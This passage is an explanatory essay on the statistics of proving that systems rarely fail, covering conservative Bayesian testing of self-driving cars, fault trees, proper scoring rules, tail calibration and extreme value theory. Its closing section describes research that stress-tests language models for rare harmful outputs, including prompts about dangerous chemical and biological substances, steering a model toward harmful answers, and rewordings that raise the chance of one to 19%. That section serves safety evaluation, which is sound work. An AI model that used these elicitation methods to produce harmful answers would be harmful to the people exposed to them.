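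They also work backwards from a desired conclusion. An observer wants to believe, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that the median time to failure is a million hours, which means a 50% chance of surviving that long. In their example of a prior that leads to this conclusion, the observer must give the system a 46% chance of surviving a million hours before testing begins, so the test adds only about four percentage points.

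### The worst prior consistent with stated beliefs

Engineers usually know something about a system before testing it, for example that a car has a simple backup system that can bring it to a safe stop. They rarely know a complete distribution over failure rates, and writing one down commits them to beliefs that they can't defend. Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to avoid this by having engineers state only the beliefs that they can justify. They then use whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable answer. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) was an early contribution to this line of work.

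*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to Kalra and Paddock's problem. A manufacturer wants to show that its cars' rate of fatal failures per mile is below the human rate, p. Its engineers aimed for a rate ε, 100 times lower than p, and have confidence θ that they achieved it. They also accept that no car's rate can be below some tiny minimum.

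For a record without deaths, the worst prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the remaining 1 − θ on a rate just above p. The second rate is just above p because a car that only just misses the target is the hardest kind of bad car to detect by driving it. A much worse car would probably have killed someone during the test.

The required distance then follows from the odds that the car is good, which start at θ/(1 − θ). Each clean mile multiplies them by (1 − ε)/(1 − p), so n miles raise the logarithm of the odds by about n(p − ε). Reaching 95% confidence means reaching odds of 19 to 1, which gives

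n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε).

With θ at 90%, the odds start at 9 to 1 and need to rise only by a factor of 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. With θ at 10%, they must rise by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's 275 million lies between the two. A confident manufacturer can therefore justify a much shorter test than theirs if a regulator accepts its reasons for confidence.

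No number of clean miles will support a rate below ε, because the engineers' only stated belief about rates below ε is that there is a minimum. The method also requires many more miles after a failure. In an example with 43 deaths, the classical calculation requires 5 billion miles and the conservative one, with θ at 90%, requires about 79 billion. The conservative figure is so high because the worst prior now places the good car at the minimum possible rate, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death in 10^15 miles, and 43 deaths are almost impossible at that rate.

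Experience in one city or with one software version also transfers poorly to another unless the second is almost certainly no more dangerous. Suppose a car has driven 69 million clean miles in one city, enough for the claim above, and the company wants to make the same claim about another city. If the company is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, it needs no further miles. If it is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million, and if it is 80% confident, about 170 million. The last figure exceeds the original 69 million because the company has replaced its direct confidence in the engineering goal with a weaker belief about how the cities compare.

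The least favourable prior also changes with the question. A safety specification that caps the probability of harm concerns the average failure probability, not the confidence that it lies below some limit. Zhao and colleagues quote an earlier theorem for the average, and warn that reusing the worst prior from one question for the other gives results that are too optimistic. Suppose an engineer is 99% confident that a failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000 and has no other beliefs about it. Before any test, the worst case is a 1% chance that the system always fails, so the average is about 1 in 100. After 1,000 clean trials, the worst average falls to about 1.4 in 100,000, because the trials have ruled out the very bad systems, which is all the engineer's argument needed them to do.

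The 99% figure still needs support. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at similar systems that passed similar checks and counting how many proved safe in long operation. Littlewood and Strigini doubt this kind of evidence. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its past projects and the analyst starts with no opinion about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so eight successes out of eight would justify 90%. But "success" here means reaching the goal of one death in about 9 billion miles, and confirming that even one earlier car had reached it would take about 27 billion miles without a death. Simulations can also provide evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and found that its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful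 evidence about the ways people cause fatal crashes, but they provide little evidence about any new ways software might cause them.

One practical response is to release a system in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a conservative calculation gives a lower bound on the chance of no failures over the next limited period of driving. The operator exposes few people at first, and the bound improves as safe miles accumulate. This is a sensible way to limit harm while gathering evidence, but it is meant to give confidence about the next stage, not about a billion hours of driving. In the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (December 2025), a co-author of Zhao's paper wrote that strong claims "remain hard to prove" even with these refinements.

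### Building a rare event from common ones

Engineers usually calculate the probability of a one-in-a-million failure from the failure rates of parts that fail often enough to test, rather than measuring it directly. They can do this with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the unwanted event and breaks it down into combinations of simpler failures, joined by "and" and "or". Suppose a flood barrier has two separate control channels, either of which can close the gates, so the gates stay open only if both fail. If each channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the failures are independent, both fail once in a million demands.

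By the rule of three, showing that a single channel fails less than once in 1,000 demands takes about 3,000 demands without a failure. Showing directly that a two-channel system fails less than once in a million demands would take about 3 million. Testing a single channel therefore takes far less time, but multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities to get the one-in-a-million figure is correct only if the channels fail independently.

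Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a power cut or a mistake in a shared manual. The probability of a joint failure becomes

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051,

or about 50 in a million. Nearly all of it comes from the shared causes, so making the channels themselves more independent in other respects would barely help. To keep shared causes from even doubling the original one-in-a-million figure, their share would have to be below about 0.1% of failures. A shared failure would then occur about once in a million demands, and showing that it is no more frequent would take 3 million demands without one. This is the same test that the fault tree was supposed to avoid.

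The assumption of independence is especially hard to defend for software. In a common design, separate teams write several versions of a program and the system uses the majority output, so it fails only if at least two versions are wrong at once. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each run once a second and fail on one input in a million. If the versions fail independently, the system's failure probability is about 1 in 100 million per hour. Without that assumption, the same test results are compatible with a failure probability anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100 per hour.

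Versions of a program written by separate teams don't necessarily fail independently. Programmers make similar mistakes, and Littlewood and Strigini explain that even if they didn't, joint failures would be more common than independence predicts, because some inputs are harder than others. If 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a random tenth of those and never on the rest, then each version fails on 1 input in 1,000 overall. Independence would predict that two versions both fail on 1 input in a million. They actually both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 100 in a million, even though they fail independently on any given input. In general, the probability of a joint failure exceeds the independent prediction by the variance of the difficulty across inputs, where an input's difficulty is the probability that a version fails on it.

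### Experiments on independence

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known experiment on whether different versions of a program fail independently. According to Butler and Finelli, they ran 27 versions on a million inputs, and the versions failed on an average of 7 inputs in 10,000. Two versions failing independently at that rate would fail together on about one input in 2 million. There were far more joint failures than independence would produce, and Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level. Other researchers' experiments confirmed the result.

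In *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of the evidence, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini still find clear support for some gain in reliability from using multiple versions instead of one, but no agreement about how large it is. A safety argument that multiplies failure probabilities requires knowing the size of that gain.

Experiments can't show that failures are independent in the most reliable systems. Knight and Leveson could test independence because their programs failed often and their 27 versions gave them 351 pairs to check for joint failures. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and whose joint failures occur once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would most likely show no joint failure. An analyst who concluded from this that the versions were independent would calculate a system failure rate of about 3 in 10 billion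 hours, which is about 300 times too low. Butler and Finelli conclude that such experiments can disprove a model of joint failures but can never validate one for ultra-reliable software.

They are more willing to assume independence for physical faults in hardware, where engineers can put components in separate housings with separate power supplies and shield them from their surroundings. They still regard the assumption as untestable at these levels, so the argument for it rests on physics and the details of the installation. Isolation does not protect against a design mistake that both components share.

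Littlewood and Strigini prefer to design systems that don't need such reliable software. They cite British nuclear guidelines that ruled out claiming a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. A claim at that limit needs about 30,000 demands without a failure, which a test programme can realistically provide. A plant that needs a lower overall failure probability has to add separate safety mechanisms, and its designers have to explain why those mechanisms won't fail together with the software.

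## Why forecast scores say little about tails

Counting failures uses only a small part of what a probabilistic model predicts, so forecasters usually evaluate the whole distribution instead. They score each forecast once the outcome is known, then average the scores over many cases. Testing the tails this way still requires a long wait for rare events, even though every observation affects the average.

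A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. The log score is strictly proper. Another popular choice is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS,

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where F(z) is the forecast probability of a value no greater than z, and 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the outcome y was no greater than z and 0 otherwise. In this section all scores are penalties, so lower is better. Proper scores discourage forecasters from shading their forecasts, but a model can have a nearly perfect average score and still understate the probability of harm by a factor of more than a thousand.

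### A hundredth of a nat

Suppose that a model puts the probability of harm at q = 1 in a million per trial, that the true probability is p, and that the model is right about everything else. Its average loss in log score is the KL divergence

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Setting this to 0.01 nats and solving for p gives about 1.6 in 1,000. A loss of 0.01 nats means that, on a geometric average, the model gave the actual outcomes 99% of the probability that the true distribution gave them. The loss is small because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the error. The penalty for each harm is 7.4 nats, but harms occur only about once in 640 trials.

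| Average loss per trial (nats) | Highest possible true probability of harm | Multiple of the model's figure | Trials needed to gain 3 nats, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.6 in 1,000 | 1,570 | 300 |
| 0.001 | 2.3 in 10,000 | 226 | 3,000 |
| 0.0001 | 3.8 in 100,000 | 38 | 30,000 |
| 0.0000004 | 2 in 1,000,000 | 2 | 7.5 million |

The last column uses the standard from the barrier example, where about 3 nats moved even odds to 20 to 1. The column makes detection look easier than it is, because all the evidence against the model comes from trials where harm occurs. In the first row, there is a 62% chance that 300 trials include no harm, and that outcome is slight evidence for the wrong model. It takes about 1,900 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harm.

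Squared error is even less sensitive. The Brier score of a yes-or-no forecast is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Forecasting q when the true probability is p adds (p − q)² to the expected score. Here that adds about 2.5 in a million, whereas the true forecast would have an expected score of about 1,600 in a million. The CRPS is the Brier score added up over every threshold, so it also gives little weight to errors in small probabilities.

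These calculations assume that someone knows how far the model is from the truth. In practice, nobody knows what the true distribution would have scored, so developers can measure only the differences between models' scores.

### A theorem about tails

More data would eventually reveal any particular error in the table. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove a more general result about properties that depend only on a distribution's tail. One is the upper endpoint, the largest possible value. Another is the extreme value index, which measures how slowly a heavy tail thins out and equals 0.5 for the heavier of the two barrier tails.

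Both behave in an unusual way when two distributions are mixed. If one river's floods never exceed 10 metres and another's never exceed 20, a record that draws even one flood in a billion from the second river has an upper endpoint of 20. Brehmer and Strokorb call a property T a max-functional if, for any two distributions F₀ and F₁ in the class under study and any share λ strictly between 0 and 1,

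T(λF₁ + (1 − λ)F₀) = max(T(F₀), T(F₁)).

A property of a distribution is elicitable if some scoring function makes its true value the unique best report. The mean is elicitable because reporting it minimises expected squared error. A max-functional is elicitable only if it has the same value for every distribution.

Suppose some score did elicit the upper endpoint. Let D be the expected penalty for reporting 10 minus the expected penalty for reporting 20. If every flood comes from the first river, the true endpoint is 10, so 10 is the unique best report and D is negative. If every flood comes from the second, the true endpoint is 20 and D is positive. The expected penalty under a mixture is the weighted average of the expected penalties under its parts, so D changes linearly as the second river's share rises from 0 to 1, and it must be zero at some share in between. The two reports score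 equally well at that share, but the true endpoint there is 20, so 20 should score strictly better, which is a contradiction.

Asking for several numbers doesn't solve the problem. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that in a wide range of settings, no finite list of well-behaved elicitable properties determines a max-functional. The approach does work for the variance, which isn't elicitable by itself but can be computed from two elicitable properties, the mean and the mean square.

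### Scoring the whole distribution

A natural response is to ask for the full distribution, grade it with a proper score and then read off the tail. Write S(A, B) for the expected penalty of forecasting A when B is true. Let G be the true distribution, let F have a heavier tail, and let M = λF + (1 − λ)G be a forecast that mixes in a small share λ of F. Brehmer and Strokorb show that

S(M, G) − S(G, G) ≤ [λ/(1 − λ)] × [S(G, F) − S(F, F)].

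The last bracket doesn't depend on λ, so the penalty for the wrong tail goes to zero as λ does, even though the forecast has the extreme value index of F for every λ above zero. Other researchers had found this weakness in weighted versions of the CRPS, and the theorem extends the result to every proper score with finite expected values.

In this version the forecast's tail is too heavy. A safety engineer has more reason to fear a tail that is too light, and similar algebra covers that case. Let the mixture M be the truth and G the model. The model's expected penalty is

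S(G, M) = λS(G, F) + (1 − λ)S(G, G).

The true distribution's expected penalty is λS(M, F) + (1 − λ)S(M, G). Because the score is proper, this is at least λS(F, F) + (1 − λ)S(G, G). The model's expected penalty therefore exceeds the true distribution's by at most λ[S(G, F) − S(F, F)].

For the barrier, suppose that 99% of the loads past the threshold follow the lighter tail, but 1% have another cause, such as a dam failing upstream, and follow the heavier one. With the log score, the bracket is the KL divergence between the two tails, which is 0.5 nats, so a model with only the lighter tail loses at most 0.005 nats per exceedance. One trial in 1,000 passes the threshold, so the loss is at most 5 millionths of a nat per trial, and gaining 3 nats of evidence against the model would take at least 600,000 trials on average. Yet the true probability of a load ten units past the threshold is 7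 times the model's figure, and at twenty units it is about 40,000 times the model's figure.

Using many scores at once doesn't help either, as Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*.

### What scores can still measure

The theorem implies that a forecast with the wrong tail can score arbitrarily close to the true distribution, so no fixed amount of data is enough to detect every such forecast. A strictly proper score will still separate any two particular distributions, given enough data.

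Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023), in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, argue that the mixing trick is also no reason to stop scoring forecasts of extremes, since it works on ordinary properties too. Mixing a tiny share of a very spread-out distribution into a forecast can raise its variance to any level while barely changing its score. More generally, they argue that a score can assess only the outcomes that the data have explored. If the sample size times the mixed-in share λ is small, the sample can't reveal the mixture. In the dam example, 1 in 100,000 trials has the hidden cause, so 1,000 trials would contain 0.01 such cases on average.

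Most safety specifications concern a fixed threshold, such as the load that would destroy the barrier. The probability of exceeding it is the mean of a variable that equals 1 when the load exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise, so expected squared error is lowest when the forecast is the true probability. Brehmer and Strokorb accept that users often care about such probabilities or high quantiles, and need the extreme value index mainly to extrapolate to them. For a fixed threshold, the obstacle is therefore the amount of data. The theorem matters when the threshold lies beyond the data and someone has to justify the shape of the tail.

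*Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* (Bladt and Øhlenschlæger, 2026) describes a way to score the shape of the tail. The method keeps only the largest observations, divides each by a high threshold taken from the data, and scores the ratios. The threshold rises as the sample grows. If the tail eventually follows a power law, the ratios come to depend only on the tail index, and the score favours the correct index.

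Simulations with a true index of 1 compared candidate values of 0.8, 1, 1.2 and 1.5. With 1,000 observations, the method did not clearly settle on the right value as the threshold moved further into the tail. With 100,000, it picked the right value every time for data from one family of distributions, but for another family it did so consistently only at the highest thresholds. The method also assumes a power law, and a hidden cause as rare as the failing dam would usually be missing even from a sample of many thousands.

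### Grading only the disasters

Most observations carry little information about extremes, but grading forecasts only on the extremes that happened can make even a good forecast look bad. The public often grades forecasts this way. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter over the lack of a warning. The scientists were acquitted in 2015. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday, which leads its managers to ask whether the demand forecast was too low. Even a well-calibrated forecast will tend to look too low if managers check it only on days when the shop runs out.

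Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show how badly this can go wrong in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and random noise. A perfect forecaster knew the predictable part. An extremist also knew it, but always added 2.5 times the standard deviation of the outcomes.

| Score (lower is better) | Perfect forecaster | Extremist |
|---|---|---|
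| Squared error, all outcomes | 0.67 | 6.96 |
| Squared error, outcomes above 1.64 | 2.12 | 1.61 |
| Log score, all outcomes | 1.22 | 5.90 |
| Log score, outcomes above 1.64 | 2.30 | 1.88 |

The cut-off of 1.64 selects about the highest 5% of outcomes, and the extremist scores better than the perfect forecaster on these. This creates a dilemma for good forecasters, because honest forecasts look poor on the occasions that attract attention. When there is little noise, outcomes are highly predictable and the perfect forecaster scores better on the extremes too.

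Grading only outcomes above a threshold r is the same as multiplying a proper score by a weight that is 1 above r and 0 below it, which makes the score improper. If g is the true density and w(y) the weight, the forecast with the best expected score has a density proportional to w(y)g(y), which puts all its probability above r. An auditor who graded world models only on the years when the barrier failed would give the best marks to a model that predicted failure every year.

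The repair is to put the weight inside the score. The threshold-weighted CRPS is

∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

with w(z) equal to 1 from r upwards and 0 below. An ordinary year now counts as well, because a forecast that gave high probability to values above r pays for the false alarm. The censored likelihood score adapts the log score in the same spirit. It records every value below r simply as "below r" and scores the probability of that event, while values above r keep their full log score. In the simulation both weighted scores put the perfect forecaster ahead again, by 0.018 to 0.575 on the weighted CRPS. *Beyond the record* (2026) applies the same idea to AI weather forecasts, with the previous record as the threshold.

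Weighting a score toward the tail doesn't add information about the tail. The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that if one of two candidate distributions is true, the most powerful test compares their unweighted log scores. In one experiment, Lerch and colleagues compared a normal distribution with a heavier-tailed Student's t. At extreme thresholds, tests based on the unweighted log score had much more power than tests based on weighted scores. The two barrier tails are identical below their threshold, so the censored likelihood score gives the same difference between them as the unweighted log score.

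Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN, learn from many datasets and can then predict a column of a new table from example rows, often as a full distribution. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) recommends proper scores for training and comparing these models. It also warns that models with nearly equal expected scores can have different tails, and that evaluating rare events can take large samples even with a suitable score.

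*ScoringBench* (2026) covers 101 datasets and finds that the ranking of models depends on the score. It suggests a weighted CRPS that penalizes errors in the tail especially heavily. But each of its five test sets per dataset has at most 600 rows. An event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has less than a 50% chance of appearing in a set that size, and a 1-in-a-million event has at most about a 0.3% chance of appearing anywhere in the five sets combined.

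### Calibration in the tail

Scores rank models, but an auditor also needs to know whether a model's probabilities match how often events occur. Allen and colleagues prove that a forecast can perfectly pass the usual calibration check, which tests whether the cumulative probabilities it assigns to observed outcomes are evenly spread, and still be unreliable about extremes. They propose a separate property, tail calibration, which has two parts.

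One part concerns how often extremes occur. The analyst chooses a high threshold t, counts the outcomes above it, and divides by the number the forecasts predicted, which is the sum of their probabilities of exceeding t. The ratio should be close to 1. The other part concerns how severe the extremes are. For each outcome y above t, the analyst computes

(F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)),

the probability that the forecast gave to a value no greater than y, once t had been passed. These numbers should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they cluster near 1, the extremes are worse than the model expected and its tail is too light.

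A model needs to pass on both occurrence and severity. A model that predicts every extreme a hundred times too rarely, but gets their relative frequencies right, passes on severity and fails on occurrence. A model can also predict the right number of extremes overall but fail on severity because its information about current conditions is wrong.

Allen and colleagues tested the idea on 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe. Two of the methods corrected the same weather model's output, one with a logistic distribution and one with a generalised extreme value distribution, whose tail can be heavier. The logistic version's average CRPS was about 1% better, so an ordinary comparison would have favoured it. But its tail was far too light, and it failed both parts of the test at thresholds of 10 and 15 millimetres, with p-values of essentially zero. The generalised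 extreme value version did much better, although its p-value for occurrence at 15 millimetres was a borderline 0.04. The tests assume that the forecasts are independent, which is doubtful because neighbouring stations share the same storms.

More flexible models can also have miscalibrated tails. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) tested three methods of forecasting wind speed at 124 UK weather stations, ranging from a simple statistical formula to a generative neural network. All three were miscalibrated for winds above 12.5 metres per second, roughly the strongest 2.5%. Adding a penalty for tail miscalibration during training reduced that error by 65% in the simplest model, but nearly tripled its overall calibration error and worsened its average CRPS by about 5%. A developer who chose models by average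 score alone would have rejected the version with the better tail.

Tail calibration is defined in the limit as the threshold rises towards the largest possible value, but an analyst has to stop at a threshold that enough outcomes have exceeded. The 15-millimetre threshold in the rainfall study was near the 99.5th percentile of past measurements, so about 400 of the 81,548 outcomes would be expected to exceed it. For a 1-in-a-million level of rain, the expected number is 0.08. Most likely no outcome would exceed that level, so the severity check would have nothing to test and the occurrence ratio would be zero, whether the model's probability for that level was right or ten times too low.

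## Extrapolating the tail with extreme value theory

Statisticians who need the probability of an event more extreme than any on record usually extrapolate from the largest recorded values. A limit theorem from extreme value theory supports this by showing that, far enough out, the tails of a wide range of distributions take the same form. An analyst can therefore fit the tail without knowing the rest of the distribution. Hydrologists and insurers have long used this method, and researchers at Anthropic have applied it to rare outputs of language models.

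### A common form for tails

Let X be a load, u a high threshold and y an amount above it. For most familiar continuous distributions, as u rises, the excess over u comes to follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(X > u + y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ sets how quickly large excesses become rare. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−y/σ). If ξ is positive, the tail follows a power law and has no upper limit. If ξ is negative, the tail ends at u + σ/|ξ|. The normal distribution has shape 0 and the uniform distribution has shape −1. The two barrier tails that no check could separate had shapes 0 and 0.5.

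A companion theorem covers annual maxima. They approach the generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution,

P(maximum ≤ z) ≈ exp{−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)},

which has the same ξ, its own scale and a location μ. The version with ξ = 0 is the Gumbel distribution, for many years the standard choice in hydrology.

The generalised Pareto form is special because raising the threshold doesn't change it. If the threshold goes up by v, the new excesses have the distribution

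(1 + ξ(v + y)/σ)^(−1/ξ) / (1 + ξv/σ)^(−1/ξ) = (1 + ξy/(σ + ξv))^(−1/ξ),

which has the same shape and a scale of σ + ξv. If excesses over a moderate threshold already follow the form, excesses over every higher threshold follow it too, including thresholds far beyond the data. But the theorem doesn't say how high the first threshold has to be. Coles (2001), in *An Introduction to Statistical Modeling of Extreme Values*, concedes that extrapolating to unseen levels "requires a leap of faith". His defence is that engineers have to extrapolate somehow, and that no competing method has a better rationale.

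### From a threshold to a return level

Coles applies the method to 48 years of daily rainfall. The threshold must be high enough for the limiting form to hold but low enough to leave enough days to fit. Where the form holds, the formula above implies that the average excess should change linearly with the threshold. In this record the line looks roughly straight from 30 mm to 60 mm and then drops sharply. Coles chooses 30 mm, which leaves 152 days, rather than starting at the drop, because only six days were wetter than 60 mm.

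The second step is to find the σ and ξ that make those 152 excesses most probable. These are σ = 7.44 mm and ξ = 0.184, and the standard error of ξ is 0.101.

The third step is to calculate a return level. The N-year return level is the level that the rain exceeds once in N years on average. If λ is the average number of days per year above the threshold, it equals

u + (σ/ξ)[(Nλ)^ξ − 1], or u + σ ln(Nλ) when ξ = 0.

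For N = 100 this gives 106 mm.

The last step is to calculate a confidence interval for the estimate. The usual interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from 66 to 147 mm. A 100-year level as low as 66 mm is implausible, since rainfall exceeded that amount about six times in 48 years. Coles prefers the profile likelihood interval, which keeps every value that fits the data nearly as well as the best one. It runs from 82 to 186 mm, extending further above the estimate than below it because the data constrain high values much less than low ones.

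The uncertainty grows quickly at longer return periods. The same fit puts the 10,000-year level at 262 mm with a standard error of 139 mm, compared with a standard error of 21 mm for the 100-year level. These standard errors include only the uncertainty about σ, ξ and the frequency of exceedances, and are calculated assuming that the generalised Pareto form is correct.

### How much depends on the shape

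Suppose the load on the flood barrier exceeds 100 tonnes once a year on average, and the excesses have a scale of 10 tonnes.

| Return period | Return level, shape 0 (tonnes) | Return level, shape 0.2 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 123 | 129 |
| 100 years | 146 | 176 |
| 10,000 years | 192 | 365 |

The two shapes give nearly the same worst load in a decade, but the 10,000-year load is almost twice as large with shape 0.2 as with shape 0. The difference in probability is even larger. Engineers who assume shape 0 and design for the 10,000-year load would build the barrier to withstand 192 tonnes. If the shape is really 0.2, a load that large occurs about once in 185 years.

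Fifty years of data are not enough to distinguish these shapes reliably. With k exceedances, the standard error of the estimated shape is about (1 + ξ)/√k, so 50 exceedances give a margin of error of about ±0.3. Reducing the margin to ±0.1 would take about 400 exceedances if the true shape is 0 and about 550 if it is 0.2, which would require centuries of records at one exceedance a year.

### Venezuela, December 1999

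On December 15, 1999, more than 410 mm of rain fell at Maiquetía airport on the coast of Venezuela. This was almost three times the previous daily record in a series that began in 1951. The rains devastated the coast and killed an estimated 30,000 people.

*Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling* (Coles and Pericchi, 2003) examined whether the earlier data contained any warning. *A case for a reassessment of the risks of extreme hydrological hazards* (Sisson, Pericchi and Coles, 2005) extended the analysis and compared the return periods that different methods give for such a day. The figures below use only data from before the disaster.

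| Method | Return period of the 1999 rainfall (years) |
|---|---|
| Gumbel, best-fitting parameters | 17,600,000 |
| Gumbel, Bayesian predictive | 2,170,000 |
| GEV, best-fitting parameters | 4,280 |
| GEV, Bayesian predictive | 660 |
| Daily data, Bayesian predictive | 260 |
| Daily data with two seasons, Bayesian predictive | 131 |

Estimating the shape from the data instead of fixing it at zero makes the largest change, shortening the return period by a factor of about 4,000. The Bayesian predictive analysis then averages over all the parameter values that are plausible given the data, and heavy tails dominate that average. In the barrier example, an engineer who gives shapes 0 and 0.2 equal weight should expect a 192-tonne load about once in 364 years, which is far closer to the return period for 0.2 than to the one for 0. The last two rows use every very wet day instead of one maximum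 per year, and then fit separate tails to the wet and dry seasons. Under the final model, a day like that one had about a one-in-three chance of occurring within 50 years.

Sisson and colleagues conclude that assuming a Gumbel distribution is very risky unless outside information supports that assumption. Coles and Pericchi warn that naive use of extreme value methods can create a "false sense of security".

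The case against the Gumbel fit is strong even though the researchers picked this site because of the disaster. If the fit's return period of 17.6 million years were right, a 49-year record would have about 3 chances in a million of including such a day, and the chance that any of 1,000 independent rain gauges would record one in that time would be less than 1%. The case for the shortest return periods is weaker, because one disaster can't rule out a return period of 4,280 years. If that figure were right at each of 1,000 gauges, about 11 would record such a day in 49 years. Coles and Pericchi also chose their refinements after the event, and nobody had published the 131-year estimate beforehand.

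Estimating the shape also has drawbacks, as Sisson and colleagues show with 35 annual maxima from San Juan, Puerto Rico. The estimated shape is 0.24 with a standard error of 0.20, which is compatible with a Gumbel distribution, whose shape is zero. The best-fitting Gumbel puts the 1,000-year daily rainfall at 312 mm, while the Bayesian GEV analysis puts it at 1,404 mm. The Bayesian analysis used a flat prior, which does not penalize extremely heavy tails, and some hydrologists told the researchers that such high levels were physically unrealistic. *An analysis of return levels of Valencia's 2024 extreme rainfall* (del Jesus, Navas and Urrea, 2025) finds that the stability of predictions varies considerably between methods, and suggests giving engineers a distribution of design values instead of a single number.

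### Rare outputs of language models

A developer might test a language model on a thousand prompts before releasing it to users who send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses extreme value theory to forecast the worst results among those billions of prompts from the thousand tested.

A prompt that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one later, because the model samples its answers at random. Each prompt therefore has an elicitation probability p, the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. An evaluator can extrapolate from these probabilities even when no test has produced a failure. Jones and colleagues convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p). For the ten highest scores, they plot the logarithm of the share of prompts above each score, then fit a straight line and extend it.

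A straight line on this plot means −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸) and the worst of 1,000 has 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has halved, and on a straight line it halves again with each further tenfold increase, so the forecast is 1 in 100 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1 in 10 for the worst of 100,000.

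For the main test, a model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues then used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the data. They were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 prompts from samples of 900 did better, with 86% within a factor of ten. Jones and colleagues' method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

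Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because that takes little compute. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled hundreds of answers per prompt and checked them for a key piece of information. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. All the tests drew the evaluation and deployment prompts from the same source, and the largest extrapolation was three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues suggest that reaching billions of prompts needs only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. That seems too optimistic, since the Gumbel fit for Maiquetía also looked like a modest extension of a line. Extrapolating the scores along a straight line likewise assumes a shape of zero. Jones and colleagues offer theoretical reasons for this assumption, but a thousand prompts can test it only over the range those prompts cover.

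Later work has made the individual probabilities easier to measure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) samples from a version of the model steered towards harmful answers, then weights each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. This can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original model but uses more of the samples on partial answers that seem to be heading towards a failure.

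These methods reduce the need to extrapolate over a model's answers to a given prompt, but not over the prompts that users will send. Angell and colleagues found that an innocent rewording could raise the probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19%. They also accurately predicted the worst case on unseen prompts, but this was an easier test than it sounds. They randomly split 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests into two sets, so nearly every request appeared in both, and the second set was only slightly more than twice as large as the first.

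*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the straight-line forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic. The unwanted behaviour was starting a response with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, 250 prompts were used to forecast the worst of 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

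They divide the forecast error into three parts. The first is noise from using so few scores, which usually makes the forecast too high and may help explain why Jones and colleagues underestimated the risk only a third of the time. The second is curvature, which makes the forecast too low if the true tail is heavier than the straight line. The third arises when deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the evaluation set happens to lack, and it always lowers the forecast. Real users send many kinds of prompt, whereas Jones and colleagues generated the prompts about each substance in the same way, which may be why their forecasts did better.

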